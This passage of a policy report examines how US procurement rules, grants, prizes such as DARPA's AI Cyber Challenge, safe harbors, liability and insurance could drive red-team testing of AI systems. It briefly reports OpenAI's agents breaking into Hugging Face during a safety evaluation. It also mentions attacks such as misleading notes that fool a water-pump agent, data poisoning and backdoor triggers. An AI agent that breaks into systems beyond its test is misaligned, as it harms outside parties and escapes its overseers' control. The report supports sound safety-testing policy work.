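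Before replacing a model, the vendor must also make reasonable efforts to let the government try the new one while the old one is still available. The overlap is at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. This would give the bureau time to replay old attacks and have a small team try new ones, but it is much shorter than the 12 weeks of a European bank test. Many vendors build their products on another company's model. If that company retires it, the vendor only has to pass on the notice within five business days and do its best to provide early access to the replacement.

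Vendors must report within seven days any material change that weakens a model's safeguards or makes its answers less accurate. But the seven days begin when the vendor identifies the change, so a vendor that rarely tests its product may have nothing to report.

A vendor shows that it complies through its subcontract terms, its subcontractors' attestations, and records of how it vetted them. These are mostly written assurances, which proved unreliable in defense cybersecurity. Agencies with the staff to do so can compensate by using their right to test. The vendor's financial risk is also limited. If an agency ends an order because the vendor broke the terms, the vendor pays at most 25% of the order's value toward decommissioning the system. On a $4 million order, that is at most $1 million, half the price of the thorough test in the earlier example.

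### Defense authorization laws

Congress writes some purchasing rules into its annual defense authorization laws, including some that aren't about the military. The law for fiscal year 2023, for example, included the Advancing American AI Act, which OMB cites as a basis for its purchasing memo.

The law for fiscal year 2026 deals more directly with attacks on AI. Section 1513 requires the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, covering risks such as data poisoning, tampering and theft. The department can then apply the framework to contractors. Section 1533 sets up a team to develop a common way to assess the department's AI models.

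These sections leave the details of testing to the department. A framework that required vendors to "address" tampering might produce little more than a written policy. If it instead required vendors to red-team each major version and report the number of attempts, officials would have something to check. The department could also specify how much access testers need by citing one of the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose.

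### The limits of buying power

Federal demand can change what vendors sell to everyone else. Schoemaker notes that companies often extend practices they adopted for government work to their commercial business. He cites NIST's cybersecurity framework, which became a "de facto standard" worldwide partly because the government is a major customer. If the bureau paid for a thorough test of the pump agent and the vendor fixed the product for all its customers, the town's water utility would benefit without paying anything. But the vendor could also sell the tested version to the bureau and leave the town with the old one. The contract could prevent this by requiring the vendor to offer the same fixes to other customers.

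A developer that doesn't sell to the government can ignore all these rules, unless Congress passes a law that covers it.

Testing requirements also favor large vendors, because a test costs about the same however many copies the vendor sells. A $2 million test would take 1% of revenue for a vendor with $200 million in federal sales, but half for a vendor with $4 million. The contractors' trade group PSC (2026) asked GSA for a phased timeline and lighter compliance burdens, and called some of the draft's obligations for developers of open-weight models unworkable. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir were among the companies with objections.

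GSA then narrowed the clause, which now covers subcontractors only if they handle government data. A small firm that supplies a component but never sees the data therefore avoids most of the paperwork. That limit is sensible for rules about data but would be a poor one for red teaming, since a malicious component can harm the pumps without handling government data. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that some commenters on the drafts were relieved by the final version but still worried about how it would work.

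Some small companies sell AI to the government. Konkel (2026), in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*, reported one such deal in October under OneGov, GSA's program for government-wide discounts. A single contract is weak evidence about who could afford mandatory red teaming, especially since the GSA clause doesn't require it.

The government has the least power to require testing when it needs a product more than the vendor needs the sale. Its contracts for AI capabilities came to $3.3 billion in 2022, less than half of 1% of federal contract spending. The amount has probably grown, but the largest developers now earn far more from other customers. Suppose a contract would bring a frontier developer $5 million in profit, and each day of delay to its release costs $500,000. A test that delays the release by more than ten days would cost the developer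 more than it earns from the contract. The agency may also have no other supplier with a comparable model, which makes a threat to buy elsewhere less credible. An agency can insist on a test much more easily when many vendors compete, as they do for pump controls or scheduling software.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government can also use its buying power to get a vendor to remove limits on its AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a vendor out of defense contracts.

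GSA released its first draft clause soon after the dispute, according to the law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. The contracting blog Capture Corner reported that the draft would have licensed the government to use AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and contained language against models refusing requests. PSC later welcomed a narrower license in the revised draft. Vendors as a group had evidently won a concession that Anthropic alone couldn't get from the Pentagon.

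The Pentagon has a reasonable case. Elected officials, unlike a company, answer to voters for how the military fights. A commander also needs to know that a system won't stop working during an operation because its developer disapproves. Anthropic's position is reasonable too. A developer may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, and it shouldn't have to supply a weapon it considers unsafe. The government could have refused Anthropic's terms and bought from a competitor without labeling Anthropic a security risk.

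Courts have disagreed about the designation. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled against a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. The majority agreed with the government that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

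The majority's reasoning could apply to almost any developer that hosts or updates its own model, since any such developer can change how the model behaves. A contract could reduce that risk without excluding the vendor. The military could run a fixed copy of the model on its own computers and have an independent team test each update before installing it. A red team that didn't know a backdoor's trigger would probably miss the backdoor, but that is true of every vendor's model, including those from vendors that accept the Pentagon's terms.

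The dispute may also affect how developers respond to future testing requirements. Anthropic limited how the customer could use Claude, which is different from building in a safeguard that stops the model from giving dangerous answers. But a vendor that saw a competitor lose defense work over usage limits may also hesitate to insist on safeguards. A contract that rewards strong safeguards would be more convincing if it also stated which refusals the government will accept.

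## Grants, prizes and shared test facilities

The federal government can pay for testing, which lowers the developer's cost of testing. This helps towns that can't afford a test and vendors that sell only to towns, neither of which benefits from federal contract terms. The government has four main ways to pay.

| Way to pay | Who applies | What the money buys | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
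| Research grant | Universities, nonprofits, small companies | A new test method, usually with code and a paper | Nobody uses or maintains the method afterwards |
| Grant or free service for operators | Utilities, hospitals, local governments | A test of one particular system | The operator would have tested anyway, or can't afford the repairs |
| Prize or bounty | Anyone who meets the rules | A working tool, or individual flaws | Entrants send in many trivial or false findings |
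| Public test facility | Vendors, researchers, agencies | Time on a simulated plant or on powerful computers | It stands half empty, or the queue is too long |

A grant program can waste a lot of money on tests that operators would have paid for anyway. Suppose it pays $100,000 each for 50 tests, but operators would have bought 30 of them themselves. The program has spent $5 million to get 20 extra tests, or $250,000 per extra test. Reserving the grants for small operators would reduce this waste, since they are the least likely to pay for a test themselves.

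### Grants to researchers and operators

Section 2(e) of Executive Order 14409 gave the White House budget office, OMB, 30 days to determine whether any federal grant programs had "available and relevant funding" for applicants developing advanced AI vulnerability detection. The last phrase most naturally means AI that finds flaws in software, so a researcher who designs attacks on AI systems might not qualify.

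The instruction was also weak, because the order provided no new money and OMB could comply by concluding that none was available. OMB doesn't appear to have published an answer since the July 2 deadline, and it is unclear whether any grants have followed. In July the Technology Modernization Fund's *TMF Call for Proposals AI* (2026) cited the order, but that fund pays for federal agencies' own technology projects, so a university or a town couldn't apply.

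Earlier federal research funding produced tools for testing AI. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the military, ran a project called GARD. According to the advocacy group Encode, GARD produced a public testbed, a dataset and training materials for evaluating machine learning models and defending them against attack. To encourage people to use such tools, an agency could withhold part of each grant until someone outside the research team has run a test with the tool it funded.

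Operators need money for tests more than they need new methods. The main federal precedent is the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, which Congress created in 2021 with $1 billion over four years. States had to pass at least 80% of the money on to local governments. The program covered cybersecurity in general, so testing an AI agent would compete with more basic needs such as backups. The program's entire budget, split evenly among the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems, would have given each about $5,000 a year.

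Free federal services avoid the paperwork of a grant, but they depend on agency staff. CISA, which offers free scans and penetration tests, had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director by June 2026, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. The executive order directs CISA to expand its services, but the Congressional Research Service found it unclear how the government would pay for this.

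The government could also require testing as a condition of grants that pay for AI itself, but it rarely does. The Federation of American Scientists' *Blank Checks for Black Boxes* reports that no government-wide AI rule covers grants, and that few of the 26 grantmaking agencies have written their own. It cites *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), a study of federal funding notices, which found only a handful that set any standard for the quality of the AI. A town could therefore use federal money to buy an AI agent to run its pumps and never have it tested. A grant condition requiring a red-team test would prevent this, provided the town could use part of the grant to pay for the test.

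### Prizes and bounties

A prize goes to the best entries in a contest, while a bounty goes to anyone who reports a flaw that qualifies under the rules. Both pay for results, so the government doesn't have to guess which applicant will do good work. Entrants may earn nothing, and some risk legal trouble if the rules don't clearly permit their attacks.

Bounties can attract more reports than reviewers have time to read. The volunteers behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed their bounty program after AI-written reports swamped reviewers with unconfirmed findings, according to *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Valid reports can be a burden too, and a bounty that pays only for discovery leaves the repair to someone else. The maintainers of FFmpeg, a free video tool, criticized Google for sending them real bugs without patches.

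Congress is considering larger prizes. The *American Leadership in AI Act* (H.R. 8516), which Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in April 2026, would have the National Science Foundation run a series of "grand challenges". For each one, the foundation would publish a problem statement, measures of success and a method for checking entries. One category is cybersecurity, and another includes the robustness and safety of AI. The foundation could therefore offer a prize for breaking AI systems or for making them harder to break, but the prize section does not require it to.

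Each winner would get at least $1 million, or at least $10 million in a separate cancer challenge. Awards this large suit a contest to build a new tool, but not payments for finding individual flaws. Companies could donate to the program, but the foundation couldn't consider donations when choosing winners. That ban doesn't cover the choice of challenges, so a developer could still offer money for a contest that avoids the weak points in its own systems.

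### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran with the health research agency ARPA-H from 2023 to 2025, is a well-documented federal prize. Teams had to build systems that find and repair flaws in ordinary software without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyzed the competition in *SoK*, using the organizers' data and the finalists' code. Many of these researchers had competed in it and others had helped organize it, so they knew it well but weren't neutral.

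Forty-two teams entered the AI Cyber Challenge, and the top seven in the August 2024 semifinal received $2 million each, according to DARPA (2024). A year later, the top three teams in the final won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, bringing the total for the two rounds to $22.5 million.

For the final, each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for using language models. The teams' systems ran by themselves for about 143 hours. The organizers had picked open-source programs that matter to infrastructure and health care, and planted 63 flaws in them. Most were new flaws modeled on old ones, so that a language model couldn't just reproduce the answer from its training data.

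The scoring rewarded repairs more than discoveries. A correct patch earned three to six points, and an input that proved the flaw was real earned one or two. Late submissions earned as little as half the points of early ones. Teams also lost points for inaccuracy. If only 40% of a team's submissions on a task were right, it lost 13% of its score for that task. Without these penalties, Theori, a team of American and South Korean researchers, would have come second instead of third and won $1.5 million more.

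Together, the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal, the figures were 37% and 25%. The teams also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first reported 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the teams had patched 12.

DARPA compared its average cost of about $152 per task with bug bounties, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. The comparison is too flattering because several tasks could concern the same flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts a proof, a patch, a verdict on someone else's bug report, or a bundle of these as a success. It gives total spending on computing and models as $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successes at $152 each. Only 79 distinct flaws were found, planted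 and real, so many successes must have concerned the same ones. The spending comes to about $4,500 per distinct flaw.

Even that figure excludes the prizes, which add about $285,000 per flaw. Charging all the prize money to those 79 flaws would overstate their cost, because it also paid for seven systems that other people could go on using. The competition's value for money therefore depends largely on what happened to those systems afterwards.

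All seven teams published their code. By March 2026, Chin and colleagues had found the systems "largely unusable outside their original teams", because the teams had built them for a cloud setup that no longer existed. The winning system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines. That description may be a little harsh, since four of the seven teams had released a local version or instructions for running one. Still, running such a system can cost more than $1,000 an hour without budget controls, which is too much for most volunteer projects and small utilities.

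Chin and colleagues built a common framework that runs on an ordinary computer and adapted Atlantis to it. The adapted system found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them severe, in eight open-source projects. Several members of the group had been on the team that built Atlantis, so the result doesn't show that outsiders can use the system easily. OpenSSF's February 2026 podcast *AIxCC Part 4* describes teams finding bugs in the Linux kernel and in CUPS, a printing system.

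DARPA and ARPA-H had expected adoption to need more money. They added $1.4 million for teams that could show they had used their technology in critical infrastructure projects, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025*. That was about 6% of what the two main rounds paid. A future competition could put a much larger share into adoption and pay it a year later, when it is clear who still uses the tools.

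### From software flaws to AI flaws

Competitors in the AI Cyber Challenge built AI tools to find flaws in ordinary software. The competition is therefore good evidence that prize money can get people to build such tools, but only indirect evidence about paying for red teaming of AI systems.

Planting flaws let the organizers measure how many the teams missed, which an ordinary bounty can't do. A red-team contest could use the same method. The accuracy penalty would also help, because it gives entrants a reason to check their findings before submitting them.

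Judging the entries would be harder. A computer can confirm in seconds whether an input crashes a program, but deciding whether a chlorine recommendation is dangerous takes a chemist. The same prompt may also produce a different recommendation on the next attempt. The competition's figures for cost and patching don't apply, because many AI flaws have no known patch.

Automatic checks passed bad repairs even for ordinary software. Zhang and colleagues ran two AI patching tools on the planted flaws and had experts review the patches that passed every automatic check. The experts rejected 38% of one tool's patches and 46% of the other's. Some rejected patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and one made an image program produce the wrong colors at the edges. A prize for making AI agents safer would have the same problem if an agent could pass by refusing every unusual instruction.

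A contest also rewards skills that the sponsor may not care about. Team Atlanta, which built Atlantis, scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to whether their systems kept running. One very large program needed about a terabyte of disk space and probably crashed some of those systems. A team could likewise win a red-team contest because its computers were the most reliable, even if another team had better attacks.

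The results also do not show how much progress the prizes caused. Language models improved greatly between the semifinal and the final, and the two rounds used different software and rules. Some of the rise from 37% to 86% would probably have happened without the prizes.

### Shared test facilities

A small vendor can't build a full simulation of a water plant to test one product, but a public facility could build one for many vendors to share. Most of the cost is fixed, so the cost per test falls as the number of tests rises. For example, a simulator that costs $2 million a year would cost $200,000 per test if it hosted ten tests a year, and $50,000 if it hosted 40.

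The TEST AI Act of 2024 would have had the Energy Department and NIST run a seven-year pilot at the national laboratories for testing the government's own AI, with some testbeds for attacking AI systems and others for practicing their defense. Encode supported the bill partly because defense gets much less attention than attack, and a red team's findings are more useful when someone has worked out how to respond. A Senate committee approved the bill, but the full Senate had not yet voted on it when Encode described it. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, and that Congress ended in January 2025.

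Several smaller facilities already exist. NIST has Dioptra, a platform for testing the security and reliability of machine learning models, and the National Science Foundation funds shared computers for AI experiments. Horizon also describes a June 2026 presidential memorandum that directs the Energy Department to commission an AI "test range", but only for national security uses.

H.R. 8516 would create a broader national research resource, with computing power, data, access to testbeds and a free tier. It would be open to university researchers, nonprofits, federal agencies and small businesses that have received federal funding. Town utilities and large companies aren't on the list, although officials could add other kinds of users. The water utility would probably need a university to run the test for it. The bill's funding section for the resource invites private donations but doesn't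 specify an amount of public funding.

### CAISI's budget and staff

CAISI is the closest thing to a public test facility for frontier models. It has the agreements and staff to test them but not much money. Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI work in fiscal year 2026, including $10 million for CAISI, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). CAISI also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts CAISI's total funding for 2026 at about $15 million.

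The same think tank estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year to do a minimal version of the job the administration has given it, and $84 million to do all of it. It bases these figures on conversations with people at testing organizations and on staffing at similar institutes. The higher figure includes work other than testing, such as representing the United States on international standards bodies.

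CAISI doesn't seem to publish a headcount, but its budget sets a rough upper limit. The Institute for Progress estimates the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people if CAISI spent nothing on computing or contractors. That is less than half the technical staff of Britain's AISI.

The administration has requested $28 million for CAISI for fiscal year 2027, up from $11 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in January that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). But a House spending bill would cut NIST's laboratory budget by about 14%, so any increase for CAISI might have to come out of other NIST work. H.R. 8516 would authorize only $10 million. In June the House Science Committee advanced a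 bill from Obernolte to write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

More money wouldn't settle who controls the testing. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says CAISI's staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office by November, which raised concerns about their independence. A developer might hesitate to share an unreleased model with testers if it thought politics could affect their findings.

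### A grant or a bounty for a small utility

Suppose the government has about $100,000 to help the water utility find and fix flaws in its pump agent. It could give a grant to hire a red team or fund a bounty open to anyone. The figures below are illustrative.

| | Grant | Bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated copy of the plant | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Testers or rewards | $50,000 for a small team | $20,000 for four flaws at $5,000 each |
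| Staff time to read reports | Almost none | $30,000 for 150 reports at two hours each |
| Repairs and retest | $20,000 | Nothing |
| Total | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| Serious flaws found | 5 | 4 |
| Serious flaws repaired | 4 | 1 |
| Cost per repaired flaw | $25,000 | $80,000 |

Most of the difference comes from the repair money. If the bounty also included $20,000 for repairs and the utility could then fix three flaws, the cost would fall to about $33,000 per flaw fixed. The bounty would also compare better if the agent had no serious flaws, because the government would save the $20,000 in rewards but would still pay the hired team.

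If the vendor ran one $80,000 bounty for 20 towns that use the same agent, it would come to $4,000 per town, and the vendor could fix each flaw in the product once for all of them. Each plant would still need its own test, so it makes sense for the vendor to run a bounty on the shared product and for each town to get a grant to test its plant. If the utility can have only one, it should probably take the grant, because a water staff of two can't spare 300 hours to read bug reports.

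## Legal protection for testers, liability and insurance

Bounty entrants can check the rules to see what they may attack, but a researcher who tests an AI system without an invitation has to work out for herself what the law allows. Suppose a graduate student suspects that misleading maintenance notes can fool the water utility's pump agent. The agent's developer also sells access to it online, so the student opens an ordinary account and starts writing notes.

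### What can stop an outside tester

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. A company can also sue under it for losses of at least $5,000, which can include the cost of investigating. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who looked up a license plate for money hadn't broken the law because he was entitled to use the database. By that logic, a student testing an AI agent probably commits no crime under the Act by typing misleading notes into her own account, even if the developer's terms forbid it. Her position is much weaker if a note makes the agent show her another customer's files.

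Copyright law can also hinder testing. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Copyright Office reviews exemptions every three years, and one of them protects good-faith security research. In 2024 the office rejected a proposed exemption for research on bias and other harmful outputs of AI, although the Justice Department had supported the idea. It found that the researchers' main obstacles came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201.

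The developer's control over access is probably the student's biggest practical problem. Terms of service often forbid users to get around safeguards, and the developer can close her account without going to court. She could lose months of work even if nobody sues her.

Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. To qualify, the researcher must be looking for a security flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make people safer. Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming* describes a revision of the department's advice to organizations on handling reports from outsiders. The advice doesn't oblige a company to accept such reports. The charging policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or private companies, and a later attorney general could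 withdraw it. It is also unclear whether an AI system's unsafe chlorine recommendation counts as a "security flaw".

### A safe harbor for testers

A safe harbor protects people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers and developers to create targeted safe harbors for good-faith safety research and auditing, available only to auditors who follow established best practices.

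A law could protect independent researchers based on their conduct, since requiring a degree or an employer would exclude many of the people who find flaws. A researcher might have to keep logs, use only their own account or an isolated copy of the system, stop as soon as they saw someone else's data, and report the flaw privately. In return, the developer couldn't sue them or close their account for the test. After a fixed period, the researcher could publish their findings, leaving out details that would mainly help attackers. The protection shouldn't cover attacks on a working water plant or demands for money in return for silence.

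Brundage and colleagues also warn against leaving a liability gap, in which an injured person has nobody to sue. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a genuine safety evaluation, so a law protecting all "good-faith testing" might have left Hugging Face without a claim. A safe harbor should therefore protect researchers from claims by the developer whose system they test, but leave outsiders free to sue over damage to their own systems.

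Some developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, voluntarily offer partial protection by publishing disclosure policies that promise not to take legal action against security researchers who follow their rules. These policies tend to be clearer about conventional security flaws than about harmful answers. A developer can change its policy, and has no power to waive the rights of a cloud company whose servers the test touches. Without a federal safe harbor for AI testing, the student's protection in 2026 depends mostly on which company's model she chose.

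### Negligence and strict liability

Developers, by contrast, risk being held liable for harm their systems cause. The Trump administration says it prefers liability to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

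The threat is weaker than it sounds, because existing law may not cover an AI agent that acts on its own. The main hacking law requires proof of intent. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and nobody would be legally responsible. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents settle how careful a developer must be, or how to divide the blame between the developer and the business using the model.

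How liability affects testing depends on its form. Under negligence, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so a documented test can be a defense. A developer under strict liability pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was.

In the earlier example, a model has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would cost society $200 million. A $2 million test has a 50% chance of catching the flaw, and another $2 million of work raises that chance to 70%. We assume that the developer fixes whatever it finds, that injured people can recover the full loss, and that courts accept the $2 million test as reasonable care.

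| Spending on tests | Expected damages under negligence | Total cost | Expected damages under strict liability | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| $2 million | Nothing | $2 million | $10 million | $12 million |
| $4 million | Nothing | $4 million | $6 million | $10 million |

The developer has a stronger reason to run the first test under negligence, where it saves $18 million, than under strict liability, where it saves $8 million. But once the developer has run that test, negligence gives it no reason to do the extra work, which would save another $2 million under strict liability. If courts also accepted the $200,000 token test, a developer facing only negligence claims would choose that. Strict liability also rewards safety measures other than tests, such as a hard limit on what the pump agent can do.

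In theory, negligence law could also require the extra work. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a precaution is required when it costs less than the probability of the accident times the loss. The extra $2 million prevents $4 million of expected damage, so a developer that skipped the work would be negligent under this formula.

Courts probably won't make such detailed calculations. A blog post from the Institute for Law and AI compares an AI case to a car accident, where a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the benefits of an SUV justify its extra danger to others. According to the post, courts are likely to ask similarly narrow questions about AI, such as whether the company used well-established safety practices.

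A company can follow common practice and still be held liable. In 1932, two tugboats without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. A federal appeals court faulted the owners for the lack of working radios, though few other tugs had them. A good published standard for red teaming could therefore raise what courts expect of developers, even if no law made the standard mandatory.

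Weil argued in a 2024 commentary for the Institute for Law and AI that strict liability would make developers ask what makes a system safe, not just which requirements to meet. He answered the objection that it would inhibit innovation by saying that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. That answer is incomplete because developers don't collect all the benefits of their models. Suppose a model produces $100 million in benefits, of which its developer earns $10 million, and causes $15 million of expected harm. Society is $85 million better off with the model, but a developer that has to pay for all the harm won't release it.

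A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, a test much like negligence. The bill includes both criminal and civil liability and covers those who operate AI agents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. It would make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

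### The fear of creating evidence

A red-team report can also hurt the developer that paid for it, because plaintiffs can usually demand a company's internal documents in a lawsuit. A report that described a flaw before it caused an accident would be very strong evidence that the developer knew about the flaw.

Suppose plaintiffs have a 20% chance of winning if the developer never tested and an 80% chance if its files describe the flaw. With the same 10% risk of a $200 million loss, the developer's expected damages are $4 million if it doesn't test. If it runs a test with a 50% chance of finding the flaw, has no way to fix it, and releases the model anyway, its expected damages rise to $10 million. Testing would lower expected damages only if the developer could fix more than three-quarters of the flaws it found.

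Nobody knows how often developers skip tests for fear that plaintiffs will use the results against them, since skipped tests leave no reports. OpenAI and Anthropic published embarrassing findings in 2026, so this fear doesn't always deter developers. Strict liability would reduce the fear because plaintiffs wouldn't have to prove that the developer knew about the flaw, though a report might still help them win punitive damages.

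One proposed solution is to make test reports privileged, so that plaintiffs can't obtain them. Companies already try to do this by having their lawyers commission investigations, but it doesn't always work. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on its data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. Congress created a clearer privilege for hospitals in 2005. It protects the analyses of medical errors that hospitals send to approved safety organizations, but patients can still get their ordinary medical records. An AI version could protect the testers' analysis but leave the model's logs open to plaintiffs. Even with the logs, an injured person might never learn that the developer knew about the danger.

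Penalizing developers for not testing would change this calculation without keeping any test results secret. If a court presumed that a developer with no adequate test had been careless, plaintiffs might have an 80% chance of winning in that case too. Expected damages would then be $16 million without a test and $10 million with one, so the developer would have a reason to test even for flaws it might be unable to fix. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, takes a step in this direction by making the adequacy of pre-deployment testing a factor in whether an AI model is defective.

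The law can also give credit for prompt repair. Federal courts already bar plaintiffs from using a repair made after an accident to prove that the product was defective before it. The Environmental Protection Agency can waive the punitive part of a company's fine if the company found the violation through regular checks, disclosed it within 21 days and corrected it, generally within 60 days. For AI, safeguards around the model and warnings to operators would have to count as repairs, because many flaws in the models themselves can't be fixed.

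Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclose information such as their evaluation methods. The disclosures might help a doctor choose a diagnostic tool. But unless the law also set a standard for testing, a developer could run a token test, disclose it accurately, and still get the protection.

Of these options, combining a penalty for failing to test with credit for fixing the problems found seems better than a broad privilege. It gives developers a reason to test and to act on the results, and it doesn't withhold evidence from people who were harmed.

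### The SAFE AI Act and open models

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have gone further than most on liability in their discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which would also require testing. The draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It would also impose civil penalties for violations and let states adopt stronger protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

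The break-in at Hugging Face looks like the clearest case for these terms, since OpenAI didn't intend it and Hugging Face had no part in the test. The case is harder if a criminal orders a model to attack a hospital, because the model is doing what its user intended. The incentive to test depends a lot on whether the final text lets a developer escape liability by showing that it was careful.

The main objection is that such terms would stop developers from publishing models openly. A developer can correct or switch off a model it runs itself, but not other people's copies of a model it has published. In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Slater (2026) complains more generally that AI policy proposals often assume one company controls a product's distribution and later use.

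If 10,000 organizations run an open model, and each copy has a one-in-100,000 chance per year of doing $50 million of unintended damage, the expected damages are $5 million a year. A company that sells access could cover this by adding $500 to each customer's annual bill, but a university that gives its model away can't do the same because it doesn't charge its users.

The objection is therefore strongest for small developers and for copies that others have altered. A wealthy company might keep publishing models for strategic reasons. The fact that nobody can recall an open release is also a good argument for holding such releases to a higher standard of testing.

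Congress could make the original developer of an open model liable only for behavior already present in the version it released, which a test before release might have found. This would narrow the developer's liability without exempting open models altogether. Mackenzie Arnold, in a statement to the Senate about stolen model weights, suggested limiting strict liability to the largest developers or letting developers apply for a safe harbor. Arnold also warned that if the law punishes developers for letting thieves take their weights but not for publishing them, a developer could avoid liability by publishing.

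### Insurance

Liability gives a vendor little incentive to prevent harm if it is too small to pay the damages, as the pump agent's vendor may be. Insurance can restore some of that incentive by making the vendor pay for the risk in advance.

Suppose the vendor wants $20 million of cover and has a 10% chance of a claim for the full amount. The insurer expects to pay $2 million, so it has to charge at least that. A red-team test with a 50% chance of catching the flaw cuts the expected claim to $1 million, so the insurer could take up to $1 million off the premium. A token test with a 5% chance would justify a discount of only $100,000. Unlike a purchasing officer, an insurer that can't tell the two tests apart loses its own money, so it has a good reason to hire somebody who can.

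Insurers have been moving away from covering AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurers have few past AI claims on which to base prices, and a model may change several times during a one-year policy. The law on who pays is also unsettled, which makes the size of a claim even harder to predict.

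Insurers face a further problem when many customers use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 utilities, each with a 1% chance per year of a $5 million claim. If their accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $50 million, and would see more than 20 less than once in 500 years. If all the utilities use the same agent and one flaw would hit them all at once, the average is still $50 million a year, but it comes from a 1% chance of owing $5 billion, which could bankrupt the insurer. Testing each utility's backup systems would help, since a device such as a float switch still works when the agent fails.

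Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments quickly approve or reject insurers' requests to exclude AI risks. They also want government buyers to require frontier AI companies to have explicit cover for AI-related risks, in either a specialized or a general policy. Two of the paper's authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which could gain from this, but the recommendation makes sense. When a policy doesn't mention AI, the developer and the insurer may discover only after an accident that they disagree about what it covers. An insurer that covers AI explicitly has to examine the risk before it sets a price.

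Private insurers are unlikely to cover the worst disasters in full. Congress faced this problem with nuclear power, and under the Price-Anderson Act plant owners now carry a set amount of private insurance and share the cost of larger accidents, up to a legal limit. Frontier developers could share costs in a similar way, which would give each of them a reason to care how well the others test. But the limit on liability is also a subsidy, because the public bears any loss above it.

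Even ordinary insurance can weaken the incentive to test if the premium doesn't depend on testing. A developer with full cover above a $1 million deductible would save only $50,000 on average from a test that halves a 10% risk of a loss above that amount, so it wouldn't pay $2 million for the test. A government buyer that requires insurance should therefore also require the developer to show its red-team reports to the insurer before the insurer sets the premium.

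## Laws that would require testing

A law can require testing from every developer it covers, while purchasing rules and insurance terms only reach developers that want a government contract or an insurance policy. Besides requiring developers to red-team frontier models, Congress has to decide which systems the law covers, who tests them and when, what counts as passing, who sees the results, and what the government may do about a bad result.

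### The first federal duty

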